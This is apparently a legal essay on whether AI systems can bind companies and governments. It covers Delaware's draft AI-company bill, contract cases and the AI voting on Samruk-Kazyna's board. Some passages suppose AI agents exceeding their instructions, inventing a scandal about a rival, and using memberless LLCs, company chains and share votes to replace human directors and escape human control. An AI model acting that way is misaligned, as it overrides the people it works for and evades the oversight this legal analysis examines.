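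Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability. Delaware would be offering users more protection from liability while some federal legislators were trying to impose it.

### Congress asks questions

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the plan. According to TechSpot, he wanted details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and he warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

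Comer's committee also complained of a lack of transparency, and the draft supports that complaint. Records that companies submit would be exempt from public disclosure, members of the committee described in the draft would have to keep what they learn confidential, and companies could not appeal that committee's decisions in court. A hotel that bought bread from the AIC would know it was dealing with an AI, but reporters and rival bakers might never learn how the test had gone. The final public report could come as late as six months after the last test, and legislators might have to decide whether to renew the law before then.

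The inquiry may not last, because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and Robert Garcia will then chair the committee. Sprunt (2026), in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, reports that Garcia has begun by preparing investigations of people close to President Trump. Delaware might be a low priority for him, although Republicans are not the only ones concerned about AI liability.

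As of 19 November, the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. No company can use it until it passes, so the only evidence about AICs is the bill's text and its supporters' predictions.

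### Banning them everywhere

The American AI policy analyst Dean Ball has suggested a global ban on AI-run companies. This would be the most direct answer to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument, because the companies could not move offshore if every country refused to register them.

A worldwide ban on AI-run companies is difficult because each country would gain by allowing them when others don't. If a small island state charged each company $1,000 a year, as Delaware does, and attracted 100,000 of them, it would collect $100 million a year, while most of the harm would fall on people elsewhere. That income could tempt a government to stay out of the ban or leave it later.

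Universal agreement may not be necessary, though. An AI-run company on an island still needs customers, suppliers and usually a bank. If the United States and the European Union refused to recognise such companies, registration elsewhere would be worth much less. They could do this without the island's consent, as they already do with financial sanctions.

A ban on registering AI-run companies would have to define them. If it covered only companies that name an AI as manager, an AI-run bakery could comply by appointing a human director, who would then sign whatever lease the AI had chosen. If it covered every company in which an AI makes the main decisions, inspectors would have to find out how closely the director had reviewed those decisions before approving them.

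## Can a machine's act bind anyone without a human intention?

Suppose the bakery's software offers a rent and the landlord's software accepts it while both owners are asleep, and nobody at the bakery reviews the lease. The sceptics argue from the Chinese room that a document does nothing unless somebody means something by it, so in their view there is no lease. The view that company law already gives AI a route to power depends on the lease being binding.

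Courts faced a simpler version of this problem long before AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal considered when a driver makes a contract at an automatic car park. Lord Denning held that the owner makes the offer by setting up the machine, and the driver accepts by driving up to it. The owner need not know that the driver exists. This fits easily within contract law. Judges mostly go by what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person, so someone who signs a lease without reading it has still agreed to it.

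### Contracts that nobody read

For software, the main American rule is section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that every state except New York has adopted. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, for example, repeats the section almost word for word. The rule covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two of them can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. The drafters' example is a carmaker's computer that orders parts when certain conditions arise and a supplier's computer that confirms the order.

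In their comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool with no will of its own, and say that the intention a contract needs comes from the programming and use of the machine. That intention therefore comes early and is very general, because someone at the carmaker decides once to be bound by whatever orders the computer sends. In Bayern's operating agreement, the founder likewise agrees in advance to a program's choices.

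In 1999 it was reasonable to assume that a program could act only within its preset instructions. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition. A baker who types two sentences asking a language model to find premises has not programmed it in the 1999 sense, since its developer trained it. But she chose to use it, and that choice is probably enough for its acts to bind her.

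Federal law has a similar rule. The E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts that electronic agents make, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That person need not be human, since both statutes count a limited liability company as a person. One of Bayern's memberless companies could therefore owe money under contracts its electronic agent made, even though the only human intention involved would be that of a founder who left years ago.

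### Tools with no will

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law covers systems that always give the same output for the same input and systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it.

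The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Judges can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the bakery's AI buys flour through a tool that an online marketplace operates, the bakery is probably the buyer, because it set the budget and wanted the flour.

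The commission's guide explains that the text avoids "autonomous" and "decision" because either word might imply that a machine has an independent will. It describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Searle could have accepted that description, so the sceptics' premise about minds is part of the official reasoning behind a law that makes machine-made contracts enforceable. The premise affects who owes a debt under such a contract, but it doesn't prevent the debt from arising.

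The model law has no force until a country enacts it. A September 2025 status overview (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists adoptions of eleven other model laws but has no column for this one, which suggests that no country had enacted it by then. Some may do so later, since Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one. Countries without it mostly rely on older statutes and on judges, who have had few cases to work with.

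### Ether at 250 times the market price

The best-known case, *Quoine v B2C2*, began with a trading program in Singapore. B2C2's program posted offers to trade ether, a digital currency, for bitcoin on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written much of the program, gave it fallback prices to use when the exchange supplied too little data. The fallback price for selling ether was 10 bitcoin, while the market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

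That month Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and new orders stopped coming in. Its software then treated some customers who had traded on credit as short of collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price left, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the market price would have been about 12 bitcoin in total. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

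A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew. No human on either side was aware of these trades as they happened. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that, because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. Boonen had chosen 10 bitcoin as a safeguard and had not expected anyone to pay it by mistake. The majority also thought that the customers had misunderstood how the exchange worked rather than a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

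Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. An optional article in the UNCITRAL model law takes a similar approach. It stops one party from relying on the other's automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the relying party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. But the article doesn't specify when the relying party should have known, which matters when a program trades at night and its owner reads the log in the morning.

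The majority's rule suits a program that somebody wrote line by line. It works badly for a language model, whose developers have probably never heard of the trade and whose user typed only a general instruction. If neither knows about a mistake, an AI could repeatedly exploit other people's errors while its owner truthfully denied knowing about them. The trial judge had expressly left open how courts should treat an AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

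### An airline disowns its chatbot

The question goes beyond contracts, because a machine can also mislead or harm people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

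The airline argued before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal in 2024 that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the ruling on the responsibility of those who deploy automated agents.

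The ruling is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and it is narrower than people often suppose. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare rules. A company can be liable for what a machine told a customer even if the machine had no power to make a deal on the company's behalf.

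In *Mobley v Workday*, another 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, a supplier of AI screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. Traditional agency law requires an agent to be a person, so an AI doesn't qualify.

This leaves a gap in liability for wrongs. An employer normally pays for an employee's negligence because the employee has committed a legal wrong, but software cannot commit one. Kolt therefore notes that it is difficult to hold a start-up's founder liable for what autonomous AI agents do. California narrowed the gap with AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI for acting on its own.

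AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new claim. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else. If the bakery's AI invents a food-poisoning scandal about a rival, the owner cannot defend herself by saying that the AI did it alone. In a negligence claim, she could still argue that she took reasonable care, but that argument may get harder. Blycha and colleagues argue that it is enough for a deployer to foresee the general kind of harm, and published incidents have already made it widely known that AI agents exceed their instructions.

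### A tax letter with no decision behind it

The sceptics' best case comes from Australia, where a computer-generated letter failed to bind the government. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest on his debt. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and explained that the letter was a mistake. An official had typed some details into a template and had not checked the letter the computer produced before it went out.

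In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges in the Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had never concluded that the taxpayer should be let off the interest, so there was no decision to enforce.

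Duncan Kerr dissented, writing that governments already relied on automated systems for large numbers of decisions and that the legal idea of a decision had to change. He worried that officials could disown letters that people had reasonably relied on. The comparison with Moffatt supports him. Both recipients believed a message from a large organisation's computer, but the traveller recovered C$650.88 while the taxpayer, who had far more at stake, lost.

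The difference is that Parliament had given the power to waive interest to particular officials, while a private company's freedom to make bargains has no such limit. A chatbot in the tax office could not waive anyone's interest by writing a letter, unless a statute gave its output that effect. Under *Pintarich*, an AI could not gain this kind of power through paperwork that no human approves.

The majority's test is a much weaker check on officials who approve whatever they receive, because it requires a mental process but sets no minimum for how much thought goes into it. If the official had glanced at the letter, thought "fine" and sent it, he would probably have reached a conclusion through a mental process.

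### The president's pen

American presidents have an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. The Constitution provides that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it", and in 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered whether the president must sign personally. It concluded that the president may direct a subordinate to affix the signature, for example by autopen. The Office relied on an old common-law rule that a person signs a document when someone else writes their name at their direction. But it said it was not suggesting that the president could delegate the decision to approve the bill.

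Barack Obama first used an autopen for a bill in 2011, while he was in France. The practice drew some criticism but became a serious dispute only in 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered an inquiry into whether Joe Biden's aides had used the autopen to make decisions themselves. Biden said he had made every decision. In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee declared that autopen actions without a written record of Biden's own approval were void. The next month Trump announced that he was cancelling every document Biden had signed by autopen. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders whoever signed them, but legal scholars generally doubt that a president can revoke a predecessor's pardons.

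Few people in this dispute object to using a machine. They disagree about who made the decision and what would prove it. A letter can be sent without a decision behind it, as happened to the Australian taxpayer, and a president can make a decision and have a machine sign the document.

Biden told the *New York Times* that for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria for clemency rather than each name. This is a harder case than a bill, because somebody still had to apply the criteria. If a future president approved a page of criteria and an AI chose 1,500 people, the president would have decided something, but the AI's judgement might have freed a particular prisoner. The vaguer the criteria, the more of the decision the AI would make. The 2005 opinion allows a machine to make the signature, but it offers little guidance on how much of a decision has to be the president's own.

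### Presuming that the machine knew

In all of these rules, any relevant state of mind belongs to a human being. Under Section 81-103 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, by contrast, an AI agent and its company are presumed to know any fact that the AI "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The AI is also presumed to have intended whatever it did or directed someone else to do, and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

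Legislators could enact this presumption without taking a view on machine consciousness. It fits Searle's formula, since an AI's action (X) would count as an intended action (Y) in Delaware company law (C). The purpose is to let a customer allege fraud without first having to search the AI's reasoning logs for evidence of intent.

The presumption about intention depends on what a prudent human would foresee, while the presumption about knowledge depends on what the AI could work out, which may be a great deal. Suppose a supplier quotes the bakery $40 for flour that costs $4,000. A busy human manager might miss the error, but an AI that has read thousands of price lists could easily deduce it, so the bakery would be presumed to know. The same rule would have helped Quoine, because a capable trading AI could work out that a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether was a mistake.

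The draft is unclear about whether the company could rebut the presumption of knowledge. "Presumed" suggests that it could, but in another subsection the company is "deemed" to know the same facts, which suggests that it could not. If it could not, an AI-run company would be easier to sue than a human-run one, and the owner would want to know much more about the AI's training.

### Binding others without holding a right

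The rules also differ in who has to honour what the machine did.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Section 14 of the American model act | Whoever programs and uses the software, in advance | The person or company using it |
| UNCITRAL model law, article 7 | Nobody's, for attribution | The user, unless the parties agreed otherwise |
| *Quoine* | The programmer's, if one side pleads a mistake | The parties whose programs traded |
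| *Moffatt* | Nobody's; the test was reasonable care | The airline, which pays damages |
| AB 316 | Depends on the claim | Developers, modifiers and users, who lose one defence |
| *Pintarich* | The authorised official's | Nobody, if the official reached no conclusion |
| The 2005 autopen opinion | The president's | Everyone subject to the new law, if the president approved it |
| Delaware's draft, section 81-103 | The AI's, by presumption | The AI-run company |

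Private law therefore gives the sceptics little support, because the human intention behind an ordinary contract can be general and years old, and need not cover the details. Their argument is stronger for public powers, where the office-holder often has to make the decision personally.

None of these rules gives the AI a right. When the bakery's AI orders flour, the supplier gains a claim to payment and the bakery takes on a duty to pay. Hohfeld called the ability to change legal relations in this way a power. The AI exercises that power, but strictly it belongs to the bakery, as does the claim for damages if the flour never arrives.

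The Delaware General Assembly's draft comes closest to treating the AI as a party. Under the draft, the operating agreement binds the AI manager even if it has not signed, but only the company and its member can enforce the agreement. The manager can decide to distribute profits to the member but has no claim to any itself. The member may also change the AI's abilities and training, and the AI could not sue to prevent it.

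Under Roman law, slaves could bind their masters without holding rights themselves. They could own nothing, but many ran businesses with funds their masters had set aside, and creditors could sue the master up to the value of those funds. Some of these slaves controlled considerable wealth, though their masters could take it back at any time. An AI manager would be in a similar position under Delaware's draft. But one of Bayern's memberless companies would have no owner to take the money back, so the AI could keep control of it without having any right to it.

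## Which private powers need a human signature

The law sometimes requires a particular kind of signatory, so an AI manager that can bind its company to a flour order may still be unable to buy the company a building. If a statute requires a "person", a company usually qualifies, and software may be running that company. A human being has to sign, appear or hold the post if the statute requires an "individual" or a "natural person".

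The table gives the usual position in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Company, land and inheritance law differ among American states and among EU countries, so some entries give one example.

| Power | Must a human sign or appear? | Can software exercise it? | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a company | Usually | It can prepare the forms | Delaware lets one company form another; a UK company needs a human director; Germany requires a notary |
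| Serve as a director | Yes | No | Delaware: humans only; UK: at least one human; EU countries differ |
| Manage an LLC | Not in Delaware | Yes, on the company's behalf | The manager can be another company |
| Make ordinary contracts | No | Yes | The law attributes the software's act to its user |
| Make payments | Often only to set up access | Yes | The bank acts on instructions that pass its security check |
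| Open a bank account | Yes | No | The bank must identify a human owner or manager |
| Hold shares | No | It can trade and vote them for the owner | The owner must be a human or a juristic person |
| Hold cryptocurrency | No | Yes, in practice | Whoever has the key can spend it |
| Transfer land | Usually | Short leases only, in England | A witnessed deed in England; a notary in most US states |
| Make a will | Yes | No | The person making it signs, normally before two witnesses |
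| Grant a power of attorney | Yes | No | A company can receive the power, with some exceptions |
| Witness or notarise a document | Yes | No | The witness or notary must be human |
| Act as trustee | No, a company can | It can manage investments | The trustee must be able to hold property |
| Start a lawsuit | Usually | It can draft the papers | A lawyer or a human representative signs |

### A seat for a human

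Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person. Delaware courts also don't let directors vote by proxy, so a director cannot appoint an AI to attend in their place.

Under the rule, an AI can do much of the work of preparing decisions. Directors can act without meeting if they all consent, which they can do by email. A director can also consent in advance to something that takes effect when a particular event happens, as long as that is within 60 days. Suppose the bakery is a corporation with one director. On Monday she approves a lease on condition that the landlord cuts the rent to $4,000 a month. Her AI negotiates for three weeks, the landlord agrees, and the board's approval takes effect without her doing anything more.

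The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The outside expert has to be a "person", so a director who relies directly on a chatbot's valuation probably has weaker protection than one who relies on a finance chief who used the same chatbot. This gives directors a reason to get the valuation through another human, even if that human doesn't check it.

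A corporation might be able to bypass its board by giving the board's powers to an LLC that follows a program. The same statute allows the corporation's founding certificate to give those powers to some other "person or persons", and this provision does not repeat the word "natural". Delaware judges might reject this reading, since it would make the rule about human directors easy to avoid.

The rules for officers are looser too. A corporation needs officers who can sign documents and keep minutes, but the section on officers doesn't require them to be natural persons, and failing to elect any does not dissolve the corporation.

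British law requires less. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company needs at least one director who is a natural person, and the others can be companies. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but ten years later no government had brought it into force. A board could therefore consist of one woman and two foreign LLCs that vote as a program directs. She would have a director's legal duties, but the LLCs would outvote her two to one whenever she disagreed with them.

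British directors must also exercise independent judgement. A director who signs whatever an AI proposes may breach that duty, but the company is normally still bound to an outsider who dealt with it in good faith. The law also imposes duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. An AI that gives all the instructions does not become a shadow director, because it is not legally a person.

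EU countries disagree about corporate directors. Germany insists on natural persons, while the Netherlands lets one company run another.

An LLC doesn't need a board. Delaware lets a company serve as an LLC's manager and lets the manager delegate its powers, which is why Bayern chose the LLC for the company without members. Britain's closest equivalent, the limited liability partnership, needs at least two members, but both can be companies.

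The Delaware General Assembly's draft on AI companies would go further and have the AI manager itself sign. The manager must document each of its actions in a "signed record". The draft defines signing as marking a record with "present intent to authenticate or adopt" it, and it presumes that an AI intends whatever it does. If the manager is removed or stops working, the company's owner has 30 days to appoint another AI and must run the business in the meantime. The draft bars these companies from banking.

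### The AI on a sovereign fund's board

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that controls the country's main national companies. The fund has $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The AI, called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses the board's decisions back to 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as a digital independent director with voting rights.

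Kazakh law appears to bar an AI from serving as a company director. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) points out that the country's law on joint stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, told an association of minority shareholders that it has its own statute, under which its only shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov answers that this provision covers only who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. If it overrode the general law, the government could presumably also elect a company as a director, which Kazakh law doesn't otherwise permit. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* also weakens the fund's argument, because it describes the criteria for choosing directors as following the law on joint stock companies.

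Ospanov asks who signs SKAI's ballot when the directors vote in writing. If an employee does, a court could treat this as delegation, and Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions. The directors voted in writing, without gathering, at 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election.

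The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote matters only when the humans are closely divided. In October 2025 the board had six human members. If they split evenly on a motion and SKAI voted in favour, the motion would pass only if SKAI's vote counted (leaving aside any casting vote). With seven humans, SKAI could turn a four-to-three majority into a tie. SKAI could also affect whether a meeting is valid. If a quorum is half of the eight members, three humans and SKAI are enough only if SKAI is legally a member.

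The board sets the terms of big bond issues and approves purchases of 10 per cent or more of another company. Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court later annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

But few people could bring such a case. Under the law on joint stock companies, a director can challenge an irregular decision only if they were absent or voted against it, and a shareholder only if it harms their interests or the company's. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and the prime minister chairs the board. SKAI's vote is probably invalid under the wording of the law, but it may keep counting for years because the people entitled to challenge it don't want to.

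The fund seems unsure what SKAI is. It notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but its later list of four independent directors omits SKAI. It still counts SKAI among its eight board members, and the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gives the same total. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, however, calls SKAI a platform that improves the quality of analysis. It also sets a target of making up to 70 per cent of decisions with AI support within two years, across the companies the fund owns, which could give AI far more influence than one doubtful board vote.

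The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn the wording. Whoever writes the prompts may therefore have a second vote. The arrangement may not last. Kemelova reports that on 1 December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of ineffective boards at the fund and gave the government a month to prepare a reform.

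SKAI had predecessors. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments, according to Fergana News. Only people and some companies can be directors under Hong Kong law, so VITAL's vote counted only as long as the firm's human directors honoured it. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company avoided this problem in 2024 by making its AI, Aiden Insight, an observer without a vote.

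These appointments tend to blur the distinction between an AI's legal status and responsibility for its actions. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), the Chinese law professor Junhai Liu argues that using AI never makes it a director or shareholder under Chinese law, but that the company using it is normally responsible for what it does.

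### Signatures for people, seals for companies

EU law makes a similar separation for electronic documents. Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a natural person can create an electronic signature, while a juristic person creates an electronic seal. Both can use the same cryptography, in which software computes a short code from the document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who holds the secret key and whether the document has changed since.

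A "qualified" electronic signature, which meets the regulation's strictest technical standard, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one everywhere in the EU. A company's qualified electronic seal creates a presumption that the document came from the company and that nobody has altered it. The seal doesn't automatically show that anyone at the company agreed to the contents, although national law can give it that effect.

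Signatures and seals also differ in who must control the secret key. For an advanced or qualified signature, the key must be under the signatory's "sole control", so a manager who lets an AI use hers undermines the signature. For a seal, the regulation requires only that the key be under the company's control, which suits a server that seals ten thousand invoices overnight.

An AI-run bakery in Lyon could therefore seal its own invoices, receipts and order confirmations. A human representative would have to prove their identity to obtain the certificate for the seal, but not each time the bakery used it. A human would still have to sign any document for which French law required a signature.

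American law has no equivalent division. Under the model statute on electronic transactions, an electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person or company adopts with the intent to sign.

### Money, shares and the power to dismiss a board

Among ordinary business tasks, opening a bank account has the firmest requirement for a human. American rules require banks to identify each individual who owns 25 per cent or more of a company, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If a British or EU bank can find no human owner, it has to identify a senior manager instead. A company with no members and a program as its manager would have nobody to name, so it would need to hire someone.

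Once the account is open, the rules are much easier for software to satisfy. In the United States, a company and its bank agree on a security procedure for transfers. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can usually charge the company for a payment that passes the check, even if nobody at the company authorised it. The main exception covers outsiders who broke in, so it doesn't apply to an AI that received its login details from the owner.

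European banks must normally ask customers for two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. But a customer can pass this check once to set up regular payments or a list of trusted payees, and later payments can then skip it. Regulators can also exempt secure payment systems that only businesses use. So the bakery's software could pay forty suppliers without anyone scanning a fingerprint.

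Holding cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank account, as Bayern pointed out, but an AI that can spend it still doesn't own it. A 2025 British statute confirmed that digital assets can be property, but their owner must be a human or a legal entity such as a company.

An AI could also use shares to control who runs a company. The registered owner of shares has to be a human or a juristic person, but that can be a company the AI runs. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. If an AI runs an LLC that buys 51 per cent of the voting shares in a bakery chain, it cannot sit on the chain's board, because directors must be human. But that rule does not restrict who appoints the directors, so the AI can use the LLC's votes to replace them all with people more willing to do what it wants.

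### Land, wills and the witness in the room

The law is strictest about documents that are rare, valuable and hard to undo. In England, a transfer of land normally requires a deed. An individual signs a deed in front of a witness, who also signs. For a company, two authorised signatories can sign, or one director in front of a witness. If the director is itself a company, the Companies Act requires an individual to sign for it, so a chain of companies always ends with a person signing.

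The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2019 that an electronic signature can be valid on a deed. It also concluded that the witness must be physically present, because existing law probably doesn't allow witnessing by video.

Short leases are an exception that is useful for a small business. A lease of up to three years needs no deed or written document if it is at a market rent, with no lump sum to pay and immediate possession. An AI could agree one by email, so the bakery could rent its shop without a human signature, though it couldn't buy the building.

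Most American states require a notary's certificate before the land registry will record a deed. The notary, who must be human, checks the identity of the individual who acknowledges signing the deed. Most states now allow this by video. In Germany a notary must record the whole contract for a land sale, but the buyer and seller can both send representatives.

An AI-run company can also use representatives. It could pay someone a small fee to sign one deed on its behalf, under a power of attorney that sets the property and the price. This would meet land law's requirement for a human signature even though the signatory had decided nothing, since it rarely matters legally who decided on the purchase.

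A will is more personal, and a company can't make one because it doesn't die. Under England's Wills Act 1837, the person making the will must sign it, or direct someone else to sign it in their presence, with two witnesses present at the same time. The American rules on electronic agents exclude wills. Some states have separate laws for electronic wills, and the Law Commission recommended in 2025 that England allow them, but in each case a human being makes the will.

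A company can inherit, though. A childless millionaire could sign a will that leaves everything to an AI-run LLC. The will would need the signature and two witnesses only once, and after the millionaire died, nobody could alter the gift simply by changing their mind.

A power of attorney also starts with a human, at least when an individual grants it. In England, that person must sign a deed. Under the model statute that many American states have adopted, the recipient must be a "person", which includes companies, so an AI could use the power through a company it ran. England has stricter rules for lasting powers of attorney, which continue after the person who granted them loses mental capacity. An attorney for health decisions must be an adult individual. A trust corporation, a type of company that must meet special requirements, can also serve as attorney for money and property.

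### Trustees and lawyers

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, and banks and trust companies have long done this work. A program can't be a trustee because it can't own the property, but a company run by a program could be one unless a regulator refused it a licence.

England's Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees of a private trust appoint an agent to choose investments, but not to decide who receives the trust's money. An investment firm's AI could therefore decide whether a family trust buys shares or bonds, but human trustees would have to decide whether to pay a grandson's school fees. The rule is unusual because it requires the office-holder to make the decision as well as sign for it. If the trustee were an AI-run company, however, the AI could make both decisions.

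Courts also hold people responsible for what they sign on a company's behalf. In American federal courts, a company cannot represent itself, so a lawyer must sign each document it files. The signature certifies that the lawyer has made reasonable inquiries. In England, a claim needs a signed statement that its facts are true. A company's lawyer or a senior person in the company can sign it, and anyone who signs without honestly believing the statement risks proceedings for contempt of court.

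In a lawsuit, an AI could choose the defendant, draft the claim and instruct the lawyer by email, but the lawyer has to consider whether the claim has any merit and could refuse to file a hopeless case. A notary checks identity, and usually whether the signatory is acting willingly. A witness to a deed only has to see someone sign, so has no similar reason to refuse. Adding another witness would therefore restrain an AI much less than adding another lawyer, although both would count as a human signature.

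### What one signature unlocks

The law requires a human signature mainly to create a company, pass identity checks and make formal transfers such as deeds and wills. In the ordinary running of a business, it mostly lets software act for the company.

Suppose the bakery's founder sets up an LLC in Delaware. She signs the certificate of formation and an operating agreement that lets her AI run the business. She proves her identity to a bank and gives the AI access to the LLC's account. The table shows what the AI can then do without her.

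| The AI wants to | Does the company need another human? |
|---|---|
| Order flour and pay for it | No |
| Hire bakers | No, though each baker agrees to the job |
| Buy shares and vote them | No, once a brokerage account is open |
| Form a second LLC with the first as its owner | Perhaps to sign the certificate |
| Open an account for the second LLC | Yes |
| Buy the building | Yes, to sign for the company |
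| Sue a supplier in federal court | Yes, a lawyer |

If the AI places 20 orders a week, it will make more than 1,000 contracts in its first year based on what the founder did that afternoon. Companies can also form other companies. If the first LLC forms ten others and each of those forms ten more, the founder will be at the top of a group of 111. A person may have to sign each certificate, but it could be a clerk at a filing service who has never heard of her. In Britain each company would need a human director, though one person could serve on all 111 boards.

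Her signature also has no expiry date, because an LLC's operating agreement can keep authorising the AI's purchases until somebody changes it. A Delaware director's advance approval, by contrast, has to take effect within 60 days.

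## Which public powers need a human decision

Public powers are harder to hand to someone else than private ones, because a constitution or statute usually gives each power to a particular office, and a court can cancel an act by anyone else. A company, by contrast, can buy a building through someone who signs one deed and knows nothing else about the deal.

An AI could hold a public office, such as housing minister. It could make a decision that belongs to the office, such as approving the site of a new town. Or it could prepare that decision by comparing sites and drafting the order, as the minister's department does. Constitutions nearly always reserve offices for humans. Legislators have let computers make many decisions, mostly routine ones that come in large numbers, and few rules limit what a computer may prepare.

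| Power | Must a human hold the office? | Must a human make each decision? | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a simple tax return (Germany) | Yes | No | Issue the assessment |
| Decide a welfare claim (UK) | Yes | No | Make the decision |
| Decide a visa application (Australia) | Yes | No, if the minister has arranged for a program to do it | Make the decision |
| Make a federal decision with a high impact on someone (Canada) | Yes | Yes | Recommend an outcome |
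| Order payment of an uncontested debt (Germany) | Yes | No | Issue the order |
| Decide a contested case (China) | Yes | Yes | Research and draft |
| Arbitrate a domestic dispute (France) | Yes | Yes | Research and draft |
| Pass a statute (US) | Yes | Yes, by voting | Draft the text |
| Arrest someone on suspicion (England) | Yes | Yes | Supply grounds for suspicion |
| Attack a military target (US) | Yes | Not for every target | Select and attack targets within limits that people set |
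| Use nuclear weapons (US) | Yes | Yes | Analyse warnings and options |

### Offices for citizens

Constitutions seldom contain the word "human", but their conditions for office have much the same effect. A member of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25 and have been a citizen for seven years. A program can't stand for Congress, and neither can a company, even though a company is a person for many legal purposes. The Constitution sets no age or citizenship requirement for federal judges. However, they must take an oath, and the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint them, so a program is unlikely to become a judge.

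Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for election to parliament become a minister, and only citizens aged 18 or over are eligible. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, nevertheless announced that a program called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". His government had launched Diella that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. Microsoft helped build the chatbot, according to Fortune (2025).

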